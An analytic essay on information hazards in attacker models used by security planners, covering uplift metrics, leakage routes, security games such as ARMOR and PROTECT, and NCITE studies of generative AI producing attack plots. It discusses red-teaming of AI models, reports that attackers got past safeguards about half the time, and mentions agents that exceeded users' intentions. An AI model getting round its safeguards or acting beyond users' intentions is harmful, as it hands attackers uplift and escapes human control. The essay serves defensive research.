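# Information hazards in AI models of attack planning built for defenders

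## Why a model of the attacker can help both sides

An attacker model represents how an attacker chooses and plans. It can be a set of equations, a computer simulation, or the text an AI system produces when someone asks it to think like a terrorist. Defenders use these models to decide where to put guards, barriers and money. Many of the attackers they worry about are irregular actors, meaning terrorist groups, insurgencies and lone attackers rather than a state's regular forces.

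Suppose a security planner asks an AI system how a small group might attack the site she protects. To be useful, the answer must show her which weak point the group would choose and why, so that she can fix it. But a group that got hold of the same answer would no longer have to look for the weak point. The planner wants fidelity, which is how closely the model's behaviour matches that of the real attackers it represents. Attackers could learn only clumsy plans from a faithful model of a clumsy group. The risk comes from faithful models of capable attackers, which are the models planners most want.

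### Information hazards

This problem is usually called an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines one as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm directly or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, so an AI system that describes a plan that could never work has not produced an information hazard.

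Three kinds of information hazard in Bostrom's typology matter for attacker models. A data hazard comes from specific details. One of his examples is a blueprint for a weapon, and the planner's equivalent would be a detailed plan of her site's security. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be enough to guide a well-prepared person without such details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea or fact, even one that is already public.

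The attention hazard is the awkward one for defenders. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search at length for the ones that would serve him best, and anyone who narrows the field saves him part of the work. So the better defenders concentrate on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to the other side. Even if every fact in the answer the planner receives is already public, the ranking she asked for is new. The public availability of the facts is therefore a weaker defence of an attacker model than it sounds.

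Bostrom left open how information hazards compare with the benefits of information, and thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazards did not exist. A planner who never looks for a weak point leaves it in place, and a determined group may find it without help. Clumsy attempts to keep a secret can also backfire, because people infer that it must be worth having. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

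### Threat modelling, red-teaming and uplift

Threat modelling means working out who might attack, what they want and how they might do it, in order to choose defences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies it to nuclear power plants. Its "design basis threat" describes an adversary that plant owners must protect against. The NRC has regularly tested plants' physical defences against that threat since 1991, with a mock adversary force playing the attackers, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. The tests are meant to find deficiencies, and serving members of US special operations forces help to develop the scenarios and advise the mock attackers, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*.

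Such exercises are red-teaming in the older sense of testing a defence. The *red team* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a group authorised to emulate an adversary against an organisation's security, so that the defenders learn what a successful attack would do and what works against it. AI developers have borrowed the term for tests of AI models. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company has used outside experts since 2022 to look for harmful capabilities and for gaps in its safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use, such as training a model to refuse. OpenAI suggests "dangerous planning" as one area to test and gives attack planning as an example. A red team's findings would interest an attacker, whether they list the holes in a power plant's security or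 the harmful things an OpenAI model will do.

Operational knowledge is information specific enough to help someone carry out an attack, as opposed to a general account of a threat. Leakage is the passing of that knowledge from a model, its outputs or reports about it to people who should not have it. How much the leakage matters depends on uplift: how much further a person gets with the model than with the public sources they would otherwise use. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

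U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

People in the comparison group keep their search engines and other ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means that the model added nothing. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. They also want the AI system to attempt the task alone, to show whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. They complain that red-team reports on AI models rarely include a baseline. Testers stop once the model produces something harmful, without checking whether a web search would have done as well.

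### Four routes of leakage

The simplest way such a model can help an attacker is by answering an outsider's questions. The US audit office covertly tested four chatbots for this. Developers try to prevent it with layers of safeguards. Besides refusal training, they may use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to spot dangerous requests or answers, and they may suspend accounts. These safeguards help, but not reliably. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarises tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

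Outsiders can also copy or steal what the model has written. Refusal training does not protect an answer once the planner has pasted it into a report and sent it to her colleagues. A US case shows the risk, although it involved ordinary security documents and no AI system. From 23 to 26 January 2024 an intruder had access to a device connected to the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a system run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Chemical facilities had used the system to submit assessments of their own vulnerabilities and plans for dealing with them. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the information was encrypted, and investigators found no sign that data had left the system or that the intruder had got beyond the device. CISA (2024) still wrote to the facilities on 20 June to warn of possible unauthorised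 access to the assessments and plans. The case shows how much sensitive information a single system can hold when defenders collect records of their weak points in one place, although CISA's account does not establish that the intruder was after those documents.

Third, the model's own files may get out, through theft or because the developer releases them. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The report's 2026 edition found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Defenders can create the same danger in-house. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) note in *The PPOu Framework* that a red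 team that trains a model to be dangerous, to see what it could do, takes a risk unless it keeps that version from spreading. A security agency takes the same risk when it tunes an attacker model for higher fidelity.

Finally, a published evaluation can show readers which attacks work. Ahmad and colleagues count this among the risks of red-teaming AI models, since exposing a little-known way to obtain harmful output can speed up misuse. They call for strict access rules and careful disclosure. Government testers face the same problem when they share their work with one another. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal on exchanges between national AI safety institutes, warns that leaked test methods could help malicious actors draw out the capabilities being tested.

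Publishing less also has drawbacks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists options that include complete silence, where the public never learns that a review took place, and a bare announcement of who reviewed what and when. The announcement exposes no vulnerabilities but gives only limited assurance. Somebody also has to decide what to withhold. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee of at least three: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no tie to the study and an outside expert. The committee would disclose that each restriction exists and give the basic reason for it, because otherwise "information hazard" could become a cover for selective secrecy. That fear is reasonable, and Bostrom also observed that policies to restrict information have often served special interests.

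### A rough test for using an attacker model

A simple illustration shows how the benefit to defenders and the risk of leakage pull against each other. Let D be the harm that defenders prevent by using the model. On the other side are p, the chance that its output reaches a willing attacker; u, the rise in that attacker's chance of success; and H, the harm a successful attack would do. Using the model is worthwhile when

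D > p × u × H

Suppose, using invented numbers, that D is 0.5 and H is 1,000, in the same unit of harm, and that the output raises the attacker's chance of success by two percentage points, so u is 0.02. If p is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.2 and the planner should go ahead. If p is 0.1, it is 2 and the planner should not. The decision changes when p is D ÷ (u × H), or 0.025, a one-in-forty chance of leakage. Few planners could say with much confidence whether their own chance of leakage was above or below that.

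In this test, u is the difference the model makes to the attacker's chance of success, whereas the U of Vaccaro and colleagues is a ratio. If b is the attacker's chance of success without the model, then u = b × (U − 1). An attacker who goes from 1% to 3% has a U of 3 and a u of 0.02. One who goes from 20% to 60% has the same U but a u of 0.4, so the added harm is twenty times as large. A study that reports only a ratio cannot settle the question, and neither can a small study. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold rise as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be large enough to detect, but a study just large enough to detect that might well miss the threefold rise assumed here.

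Access control lowers p. One example is tiered access, in which vetted users get a more capable or less restricted version of a model than the public does. Removing detail lowers u. With p still at 0.1, an edited answer that cuts u to 0.004 lowers the expected harm to 0.4, and the model passes the test again. But the planner needed that detail too, and if the edited answer prevents only 0.3 units of harm, the model fails. Secrecy has a similar drawback, since guards who never see the answer cannot act on it. Repairing the weak point quickly has less of a drawback than either. If she does so before the answer leaks, u for that site falls towards zero, though the general idea may still be useful elsewhere.

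The test leaves out a good deal, including differences between attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes lone actors, who gain mainly information and remain short of expertise and practical ability, from organised groups, which can pool skills and put the same information to use. Insiders can get round controls that would stop an outsider. The value of u therefore varies between attackers, and the review recommends separate estimates for different kinds of user.

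The number of attackers and attempts also matters. The illustration has one attacker making one attempt, but a leaked answer might reach several groups, or tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) accounts for this with a "volume uplift", which is the number of actors times the attempts per actor with AI, divided by the same product without AI. In that model of cyberattacks, AI generally raised the total number of attempts, although the total fell in one espionage scenario.

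### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Estimates of p and u must be based on evidence about misuse. Goldstein (Georgetown University) and Sastry (OpenAI) sort that evidence into three stages.

The first question, called plausibility, is whether a given system can do a given harmful thing at all. Red-teaming the AI model is the usual way to find out, and a advantage is that developers can do it before release. A positive result shows that something can happen once. A negative result is harder to interpret, because a better-worded request, extra tools or another try might have succeeded, and testers have no clear way to tell when they have looked hard enough.

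Performance covers how well and how reliably the system does a task, at what cost, and whether it beats the alternatives. Estimates of u are based on performance. Goldstein and Sastry cite a June 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology obtained dangerous biological information from chatbots. Policymakers and the press took notice, but the exercise included no comparison with tools such as Google, and later studies that measured uplift had more mixed results. Even careful experiments are limited because researchers cannot ethically give a new system to a real terrorist group. Such a group might also be using a version without safeguards, so testing only the public version could understate what the group can do.

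Observed use is the record of who has used a system, for what purpose and how often. Companies can monitor their own services, and journalists and independent investigators can look for traces of models that run elsewhere. This record is a check on analysts who assume that an adversary would act as they would. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US government analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. However, people who plan violence try to avoid detection, and the cases that are discovered may differ systematically from those that are not. A group that had no use for earlier models may also adopt a later one.

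## Security games: modelling an attacker's choices without the methods

The planner in the earlier illustration had to worry about leakage because the answer she received described an attack. With a security game, she could use a few numbers for each site to work out which one an attacker would choose and how often to guard each. The game contains nothing about how anyone would carry out the attack.

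Most security games are Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it and responds. The defender goes first and commits to odds rather than a fixed schedule, such as a 70% chance of a patrol at one site each day and a 30% chance at another. The attacker watches until he knows the odds, then picks the target that suits him best. He does not know where the patrol will be on the day he strikes because, as *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) explains, he has to plan the attack before the defender draws that day's schedule.

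The defender's commitment is believable because patrols go out day after day. According to *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), a defender can build a reputation for choosing her actions with particular probabilities, provided that the attacker watches before he acts. Commitment can also benefit the player who makes it. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) gives a small abstract game in which the first player gets 3 if both sides choose at the same time. If she commits in advance to choosing between her two options by coin toss, the other player changes his response and she can expect 4.5.

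### Players, odds and payoffs

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) sets out the standard form of a security game and proposes using such games to plan the oversight of AI systems. The defender has a limited number of guards or patrols to spread over a set of targets. A target's coverage probability, c, is the chance that it is guarded when attacked. Each target also has four payoffs: one for each side if it is attacked while guarded, and one for each side if it is attacked while unguarded.

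Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, use a target where an attack is worth 5 to the defender if a guard is there and −20 if not. The attacker's payoffs are −10 and 30. Their expected payoffs are therefore

Defender: 5c − 20(1 − c) = 25c − 20

Attacker: −10c + 30(1 − c) = 30 − 40c

Once coverage passes 75%, the attacker expects to lose by striking this target. The defender's problem is to choose the coverage probabilities for all the targets at once. She wants the highest expected payoff at whichever target the attacker picks, and three conditions bind her:

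- each coverage probability lies between 0 and 1;
- together they add up to no more than the number of guards;
- the attacker picks the target with the highest expected payoff for him.

The defender's decision problem thus contains the attacker's. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) uses a security game of this kind to demonstrate software for such two-level problems. If several targets are equally attractive, the usual convention is that the attacker picks the one the defender would prefer. This favours the defender, but she can often bring about that choice by shifting the odds very slightly.

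The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether it has a guard, which keeps the problem small. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten guards at 100 targets, but the defender needs only 100 coverage probabilities, one for each target. Attack methods affect the game only through the payoffs. Whoever sets the payoffs must consider how much damage an attack could do and how likely a guard would be to stop it, but the model doesn't include that reasoning.

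### One patrol and two sites

Suppose the planner has one patrol and two sites to guard. She loses 10 if an attack succeeds at the first site, 4 if one succeeds at the second, and nothing if the attacked site is guarded. The attacker wants to do as much damage as he can. If she guards the first site with probability c, her expected loss is 10 × (1 − c) when he attacks the first site and 4 × c when he attacks the second. The two are equal when c is 5/7. If she guards the first site more often than that, he attacks the second, and if she guards it less often, he attacks the first, so her expected loss is higher in both cases.

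| Schedule | Where the attacker goes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard the first site | The second | 4 |
| Guard each site half the time | The first | 5 |
| Guard the first site 5/7 of the time | Either | 20/7, about 2.9 |
| The same, but he learns the day's draw | Whichever has no patrol | 40/7, about 5.7 |

The planner calculated the 5/7 schedule for an attacker who already knows the odds, so publishing them cannot raise her expected loss above 20/7. If the day's draw leaks, her expected loss doubles, and is then higher than under the best fixed schedule. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that, in general, random scheduling does no better than the best fixed schedule once the attacker can see the draw.

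The table of site values needs protection too. If there were a third site, where an attack would cause a loss of 1, the best schedule would leave it unguarded, because even a certain loss of 1 is smaller than 20/7. An attacker who knows the values would ignore the third site, but one who does not might waste his attack there. If he chose among the three sites at random, the expected loss would be about 2.2 instead of 2.9. The table would also stay useful to him after the patrols changed, because it ranks the sites by loss, and this is the kind of ranking that worried Bostrom.

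However, the exact odds reveal part of the table. Anyone who knows that the planner guards the two sites 5/7 and 2/7 of the time, and assumes that she is playing this game, can work out that the first site is worth two and a half times as much as the second. Her guarantee of 20/7 still holds, because she calculated it for an attacker who already knew the values. Real attackers may know less, so she still has a reason to keep the exact figures secret.

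The defender may also be unsure whether the attacker can observe her odds of guarding each target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that the best odds to commit to are often also sound against an attacker who cannot observe them. The proof assumes that the attacker strikes a single target and that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. It does not extend to several attacks at once.

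### Checkpoints at Los Angeles and marshals on flights

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a system called ARMOR to choose where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals the dog teams should patrol. The police had previously rotated their checkpoints, with some random changes, but never used the same place two days running. In simulations by Jain and colleagues, an attacker could exploit habits like that with simple pattern recognition.

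ARMOR allows for more than one type of attacker. The police might enter a 20% chance that they face a well-financed group and an 80% chance that they face an amateur, with separate payoffs for each. Security experts supply those payoffs, since nobody can ask the attackers. The two sides' payoffs need not be exact opposites, because even an attacker who fails may value the publicity.

The developers published the algorithm and the structure of the game in a journal, but kept confidential the formulas that turn airport conditions into payoffs. The software ran on machines with no network connection.

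The evidence that ARMOR helped is encouraging but weak. Checkpoints detected four drug offences in the 15 months before the system arrived and 30 in 2008, its first full year. Jain and colleagues warn against reading too much into the increase, because the number of checkpoints also varied. Drug offences are also an odd measure, because a careless driver with drugs in the car is not much like a terrorist who has studied the checkpoints for weeks.

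The simulations gave a clearer result. Three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the defender an average score of 1.11, while six teams spread evenly at random gave −1.47. However, the simulated attacker behaved just as the game assumed, so the comparison shows that the software solves the game well but not whether real attackers behave that way. A proper field trial would have had to alternate the old and new schedules for months while everything else stayed the same. It would also have needed attackers to respond to each schedule as though it were permanent.

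In October 2009 the US Federal Air Marshal Service started a pilot of a related system, IRIS, to schedule its officers on international flights. One week's data covered 2,571 flights, so filling in the table of values with four payoffs per flight would have meant entering 10,284 numbers. The developers had officials score general attributes of flights instead, which cut the number to 114. The marshals also needed schedules they could fly, since an officer in New York cannot board a plane in Los Angeles.

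In tests with real flight data but invented payoffs, random coverage did 19% worse than IRIS across the largest region. The air marshals ran their own evaluation and told the developers that the system met their requirements, but they disclosed no details. Outsiders know little more than that the agency was satisfied enough to begin a pilot. This secrecy protects the schedule but also keeps them from checking whether it works.

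### Attackers who make mistakes

ARMOR and IRIS both assume that the attacker always picks his best target. People are less reliable than that. Quantal response is a way of modelling this: the attacker usually prefers better targets but sometimes picks a worse one, and the more a mistake would cost him, the less often he makes it. If Gᵢ is his expected gain at site i, then

chance that he attacks site i = e^(λGᵢ) ÷ (e^(λG₁) + … + e^(λGₙ))

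When λ (lambda) is zero, the attacker chooses a target at random. As λ rises, he comes closer to always choosing the best one.

In the two-site example, let the attacker's gain equal the planner's loss. If the attacker chose at random, the planner should always guard the first site, and her expected loss would be 2. But with that schedule she would lose 4 to a perfectly rational attacker. With λ at 0.5, the best schedule guards the first site about 78% of the time and has an expected loss of about 2.76, which rises to 3.12 if the attacker is perfectly rational. The 5/7 schedule has an expected loss of 20/7 (about 2.86) against any of these attackers, so modelling the attacker's mistakes helps her only slightly here.

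The US Coast Guard's PROTECT system, in use at the Port of Boston from April 2011, was the first real deployment of quantal response in security, as far as An and colleagues knew. They used Coast Guard experts and the Boston payoffs to set a plausible range for λ of 0.5 to 4, and chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result across that range. In simulations, the resulting schedule did better over the range than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker, and its advantage grew when patrols did not go exactly to plan. A schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker tends to leave several targets equally exposed, so a missed patrol at any of them creates a new weakest point.

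PROTECT also has better field evidence than its predecessors. Before it was used in Boston, patrols dropped on one day of the week and peaked on another, and more valuable areas did not consistently get more visits. Afterwards, the weekly dip disappeared and coverage followed value more closely. A Coast Guard red team, which plays the attacker to test the port's defences, judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began to report illicit activity, which was absent from earlier records, without extra boats or staff.

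Some of that improvement may have come from better guidance on how to patrol, which the Coast Guard gave crews at the same time. An and colleagues credit the two changes jointly. PROTECT also treated the attacker's gain as exactly the defender's loss, a simplification that the Coast Guard planned to relax. Above all, there were few real attacks to learn from. Milind Tambe led the academic team behind these systems, which found historical data for airports and ports sorely lacking, whereas in his work on poaching, rangers had plenty of past incidents, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016). Experiments with human subjects supported quantal response in general, but the value of 1.5 for λ rests on expert judgement and calculations with the Boston payoffs, not on records of real attacks. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) takes up the problem of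 getting λ wrong. It examines quantal response as insurance against a mistaken model of the attacker, in games where defenders use deception to protect industrial systems.

### The dispute over the bioterrorism risk model

The US government had meanwhile modelled attackers very differently. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a Bioterrorism Risk Assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. Its analysts divided an attack into a long chain of events, including terrorists' decisions such as their choice of target, and asked experts for the probability of each.

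The National Research Council, a body that advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment in 2008 and objected to this treatment of decisions. A terrorist, unlike an earthquake, may look for the least protected city. The council thought the analysis should use his aims and what he can see of the defences to calculate how likely he is to choose a course of action. It also found mathematical errors and disease models more detailed than the data could support. It advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had fixed the problems, and suggested three alternatives, one of which was a game.

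In a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, several committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) illustrated the argument by imagining the method applied to the attacks of 11 September 2001 before they happened. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and to the choice of weapon. Multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant, although the attackers chose both deliberately.

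DHS rejected much of this. In a reply to the council's draft, DHS (2008) wrote that its intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities. It acknowledged only one mathematical error, which had not affected the results. A simpler analysis, run in parallel, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. It also objected that the council's alternatives assumed a terrorist who knew which choices would do the most harm, when even the government could not always predict that. It wanted models to use the consequences a terrorist expects, which may be quite different from the real ones. In public, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later versions.

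The argument continued in journals, partly between the same people. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of expert probabilities; Bennett had managed the DHS assessment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that a ranking can change the behaviour it is meant to predict. Brown had sat on the council's committee. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. He might avoid the top two because he expects strong defences there, reject the bottom two as unlikely to succeed, and choose the middle one, which would make the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might copy the top option, which would make the ranking come true. The second case is the worse information hazard because the defenders have done research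 that the attacker would otherwise have had to do himself.

Even if the ranking stays secret and the defender's estimates are accurate, she can misallocate her budget by ignoring what the attacker could still learn. In another example from Brown and Cox, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A defender who looks only at those figures would protect against B alone. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that he learns it will fail and switches to A. With the losses in their example, defending against B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the same budget between A and B saves 576,000.

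The council had the better argument about structure, because a fixed probability cannot show how an attacker would respond to a new defence, and officials need to know that when deciding where to spend money. But DHS was right that a perfectly informed attacker is also unrealistic, and quantal response is one way to allow for an attacker's mistakes. Both approaches rely on guesswork. A security game requires experts to guess what terrorists want instead of what they will do, and the quality of its results depends on those guesses.

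### Language models as players

Most work so far gives the attacker a short list of targets and a formula for choosing among them, but some recent attacker models do more. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed very few intelligent attackers for testing patrols, and builds one to test teams of patrol robots. To succeed, its simulated intruder must spend a set time at a location without a robot arriving. An intruder model that predicted gaps in a real patrol well would be more sensitive than a set of published patrol odds, because it would in effect help to reveal the patrol randomly chosen for that day.

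More realistic games can raise a similar problem. *GUARD* (2025) provides software that builds security games from data, so that researchers can compare algorithms under more realistic conditions. Each game includes a matrix of target values. The matrix is harmless enough in a test case, but it becomes more sensitive as its values approach those in the table that an agency has to keep secret.

*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) changes the game more fundamentally by replacing the formula with a language model, which produces each player's message or action from a written description of the situation. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) argues that fixed lists of moves and payoffs cannot capture natural language or the way people form beliefs. Using a language model may well make the game more realistic, but it also makes the attacker's reasoning harder to inspect, because the framework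 treats the model as a black box, whereas anyone can check the arithmetic behind the 5/7.

It is also unclear whose behaviour such a player represents. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models playing two standard games reached the outcomes theory predicts or strayed from them because of built-in biases. They also measured how consistent the models were across languages. If a simulated attacker chose a different target because the planner prompted it in French, its choice would be a poor guide to any real group's behaviour.

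The main change for information hazards is what the model can produce. The simulated attacker in ARMOR could only pick a road or stay away. A simulated attacker that answers in free text can explain how it would proceed, and that explanation may contain operational knowledge even if the planner asked only for a choice of target. Some analysts want the explanation itself, including those in US homeland security who have used language models to generate written attack plots.

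## Generative AI as a source of plots for US homeland security analysts

Researchers at the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, have written a guide to help US homeland security teams think up attacks with generative AI. DHS supports the centre under a ten-year agreement that began in 2020, and has awarded it more than $58 million so far, according to NCITE (2026). The psychologist Sam Hunter and the informatics researcher Joel Elson lead a project on AI and "malevolent creativity", one of the centre's 17 projects for the research year that began in September 2026.

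### The case for thinking like a creative terrorist

Malevolent creativity means coming up with new ideas intended to do harm. In *Opportunities for using generative AI for malevolent creativity information gathering*, d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues (2025) argue that terrorist groups depend on it because threat assessments tend to miss attacks nobody has tried before. They argue that defenders should therefore go through the same creative process with the same tools, and design countermeasures before an attacker thinks of the same attacks.

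A new method may well get past defences that planners built against old ones, but an attacker can also succeed with a familiar method. The simulated attacker in ARMOR, the Los Angeles airport system, needed only a road without a checkpoint.

The proposal that defenders should practise creativity predates the guide. In *Creativity training needs assessment for homeland security enterprise*, d'Amato and Hunter (2023) searched two databases of job descriptions, one of them military, for tasks and skills that match the creative process. They concluded that security agencies should train staff in creative problem-solving and set aside time for it, for instance in red-teaming exercises. Their method can show that the jobs call for creativity, but not that trained analysts stop more attacks.

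Two later works discuss how attackers could use AI, but neither reports an experiment. *Examining Artificial Intelligence and its Role in Malevolent Creativity and Innovation*, a primer by d'Amato, Scott and colleagues (2024), was written to prepare security agencies for attackers who use AI to devise new threats. *Harnessing Harm*, a review by d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues (2025), covers how AI could assist a malicious person at each stage of creative work, from framing a problem to planning how to carry out a solution.

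### A public guide to imagining attacks

The August 2025 guide for "operational teams" explains how to word requests so that a generative AI system simulates malicious uses of the technology. Its stated aim is to help teams identify and assess threats faster. D'Amato and colleagues call the approach "controlled, ethical prompt engineering".

The guide's public abstract does not list those controls. The phrase could refer to careful wording, which limits what the model writes, or to rules on where analysts may run the model, who may read its answers and when to delete them, which limit who sees the output. A team that relies only on careful wording could still have a file of plots stolen in a break-in like the one CISA reported.

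Anyone can find the guide's title, authors and abstract in the university's online repository. The listing reveals little, since most people who have used a chatbot could guess that one might help to brainstorm an attack. The guide's content matters more. If its prompts are ones an ordinary chatbot will answer, they add little to what an attacker could ask for himself, but they may also give analysts rather tame plots. If they draw out answers that the model would otherwise refuse, they would help an attacker too, and the case for restricting the guide becomes much stronger.

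Even then, the guide would add little for an attacker who already has a model without safeguards, because he has no refusals to overcome. Publication also has the benefits of reaching small local teams and letting outsiders criticise the method. The plots that teams produce with the guide are probably a greater hazard than the guide itself, because a team will ask about the places it protects and may add details that no outsider has.

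### Pranks as a stand-in for plots

NCITE's researchers cannot ask volunteers to plan real attacks, so they have used milder tasks. For *AI Made Me Do It*, a poster prepared before the 2024 US presidential election, Theobald, d'Amato and colleagues recruited 180 people online and told them that a fictional opposing team posed a social threat. Each person had five minutes to prepare before describing a prank against that team. Sixty-four had a chatbot to help them, 47 had a talking avatar, and 69 had only a digital notebook.

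People who used AI to gather information came up with more original pranks, but the people without AI came up with the most harmful ones. The researchers had predicted that AI would make the pranks more original, better and more harmful. People who used AI did better when they gathered information with it and invented the pranks themselves than when they left the inventing to AI. Those who asked the chatbot to evaluate their ideas ended up with more harmful ones.

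These results provide little evidence about uplift. The comparison group had a notebook but no search engine, a weaker baseline than Vaccaro and colleagues ask for. Participants had only five minutes to plan a prank against an imaginary team, which is very different from planning a terrorist attack. Chatbots have also improved greatly since the study.

The March 2025 studies by Hunter and Elson, *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity*, looked more closely at safeguards and found that an AI tool with ethical constraints suppressed harmful ideas. Hunter and Elson concluded that such safeguards are helpful overall and can prevent people from planning attacks. The first conclusion follows from the result, but the second is a large step, because people who have fewer harmful ideas in a study might never have acted on one anyway, and a determined attacker can choose another tool.

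Both sets of results are awkward for defenders. If safeguards suppress harmful ideas, an analyst who asks an ordinary chatbot to imitate a terrorist gets a toned-down, less realistic imitation. She could switch to a model without safeguards, but its answers would be more dangerous if they leaked. And if people have better ideas when they do the inventing themselves, she might learn more by asking the chatbot only for background and devising the plots herself. The guide covers both information gathering and idea generation, and the poster supports information gathering more strongly.

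### Agents and robots

In September 2025 the centre began a project on AI agents, which make decisions and act with some independence, and on robots. NCITE's *Malevolent Creativity* (2025), a summary of the project, sets out three phases:

- a systematic review of documented and potential malicious uses, based on threat reports and on primary sources such as chat logs and court documents;
- two experiments on what leads people to have harmful ideas;
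- work with DHS to turn the findings into guidance, workshops and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario.

The planned experiments would vary how strongly participants felt part of a group and whether harming the other side seemed justified as defence or as offence. They would also compare people who used AI to find information or make plans with people who let it come up with the ideas. The summary lists DHS's intelligence office, the National Counterterrorism Center and Customs and Border Protection among the intended users.

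The researchers expected that access to agents or robots would lead to more harmful and novel ideas when participants felt strong group loyalty and thought harm was justified. They also expected that having AI invent ideas would carry different risks from using it for information or planning. The earlier poster's prediction about harm turned out to be wrong, which is a reason to treat these predictions cautiously.

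*Examining Agentic AI-Human Collaboration in Malevolent Creativity* (d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues, June 2026) studied people who handed harmful planning tasks to an autonomous AI system that then began to exceed or contradict their intentions. People's trust in the system and their willingness to act on its output depended heavily on whether it behaved as they expected. Their wish to carry out an idea varied with what the system produced, whereas their trust depended more on attitudes they already held.

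This may be useful to someone trying to understand attackers, because an agent that behaves unpredictably could put off the person using it. But the published abstract reports no comparison between strong and weak group loyalty, or between defensive and offensive justification, so as far as the public record shows, the project's main prediction remains untested.

The planned review poses an information hazard of its own. It is meant to be a structured catalogue of malicious uses, both documented and merely plausible, with threats from agents and robots listed separately. Unlike the documented uses, the plausible ones are new, and collecting them would save an attacker some of the searching that Bostrom described.

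There may be few documented cases to collect. In *Next-Generation Terrorism*, d'Amato, Boira-Lopez and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that malicious use of AI agents is still uncommon, and they forecast hypothetical cases based on how terrorists have adopted technology before. In *Examining the Malign Use of AI*, Elson, Hunter and colleagues (2025) compared ten real cases of malicious AI use, which included fraud, harassment and influence operations as well as violence. Forecasting makes sense when waiting for evidence could mean waiting for an attack, but analysts have little to check the forecasts against.

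### Would more plots lead to better defences?

The best argument for AI-generated plots is that analysts may be too quick to dismiss threats they have not seen before. NCITE's *How can terrorists use AI, the metaverse, and video games* calls this "novel threat bias". It describes the current stage of the work, which includes a planned case report on past failures to assess emerging attack methods, an experiment that compares AI with and without safeguards on harmful and neutral tasks, and another that varies the AI's apparent personality.

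The case report could be valuable, but past failures alone cannot show that analysts are biased. Analysts have presumably also dismissed many strange ideas that never led to an attack. A fair study would count those too, because taking every novel idea seriously would have prevented the failures but wasted time on the ideas that came to nothing.

In *Emerging Threats and Security Planning*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson and Frelinger (2009) worried that security planners already faced more imagined attacks than they could deal with, and that those who responded to each one would be pulled in many directions at once. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Research on Movie-Plot Threats* (2009), classed the paper as research on "movie-plot threats", his name for vivid and very specific scenarios. Generative AI makes the problem worse because it can supply such plots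 almost without limit.

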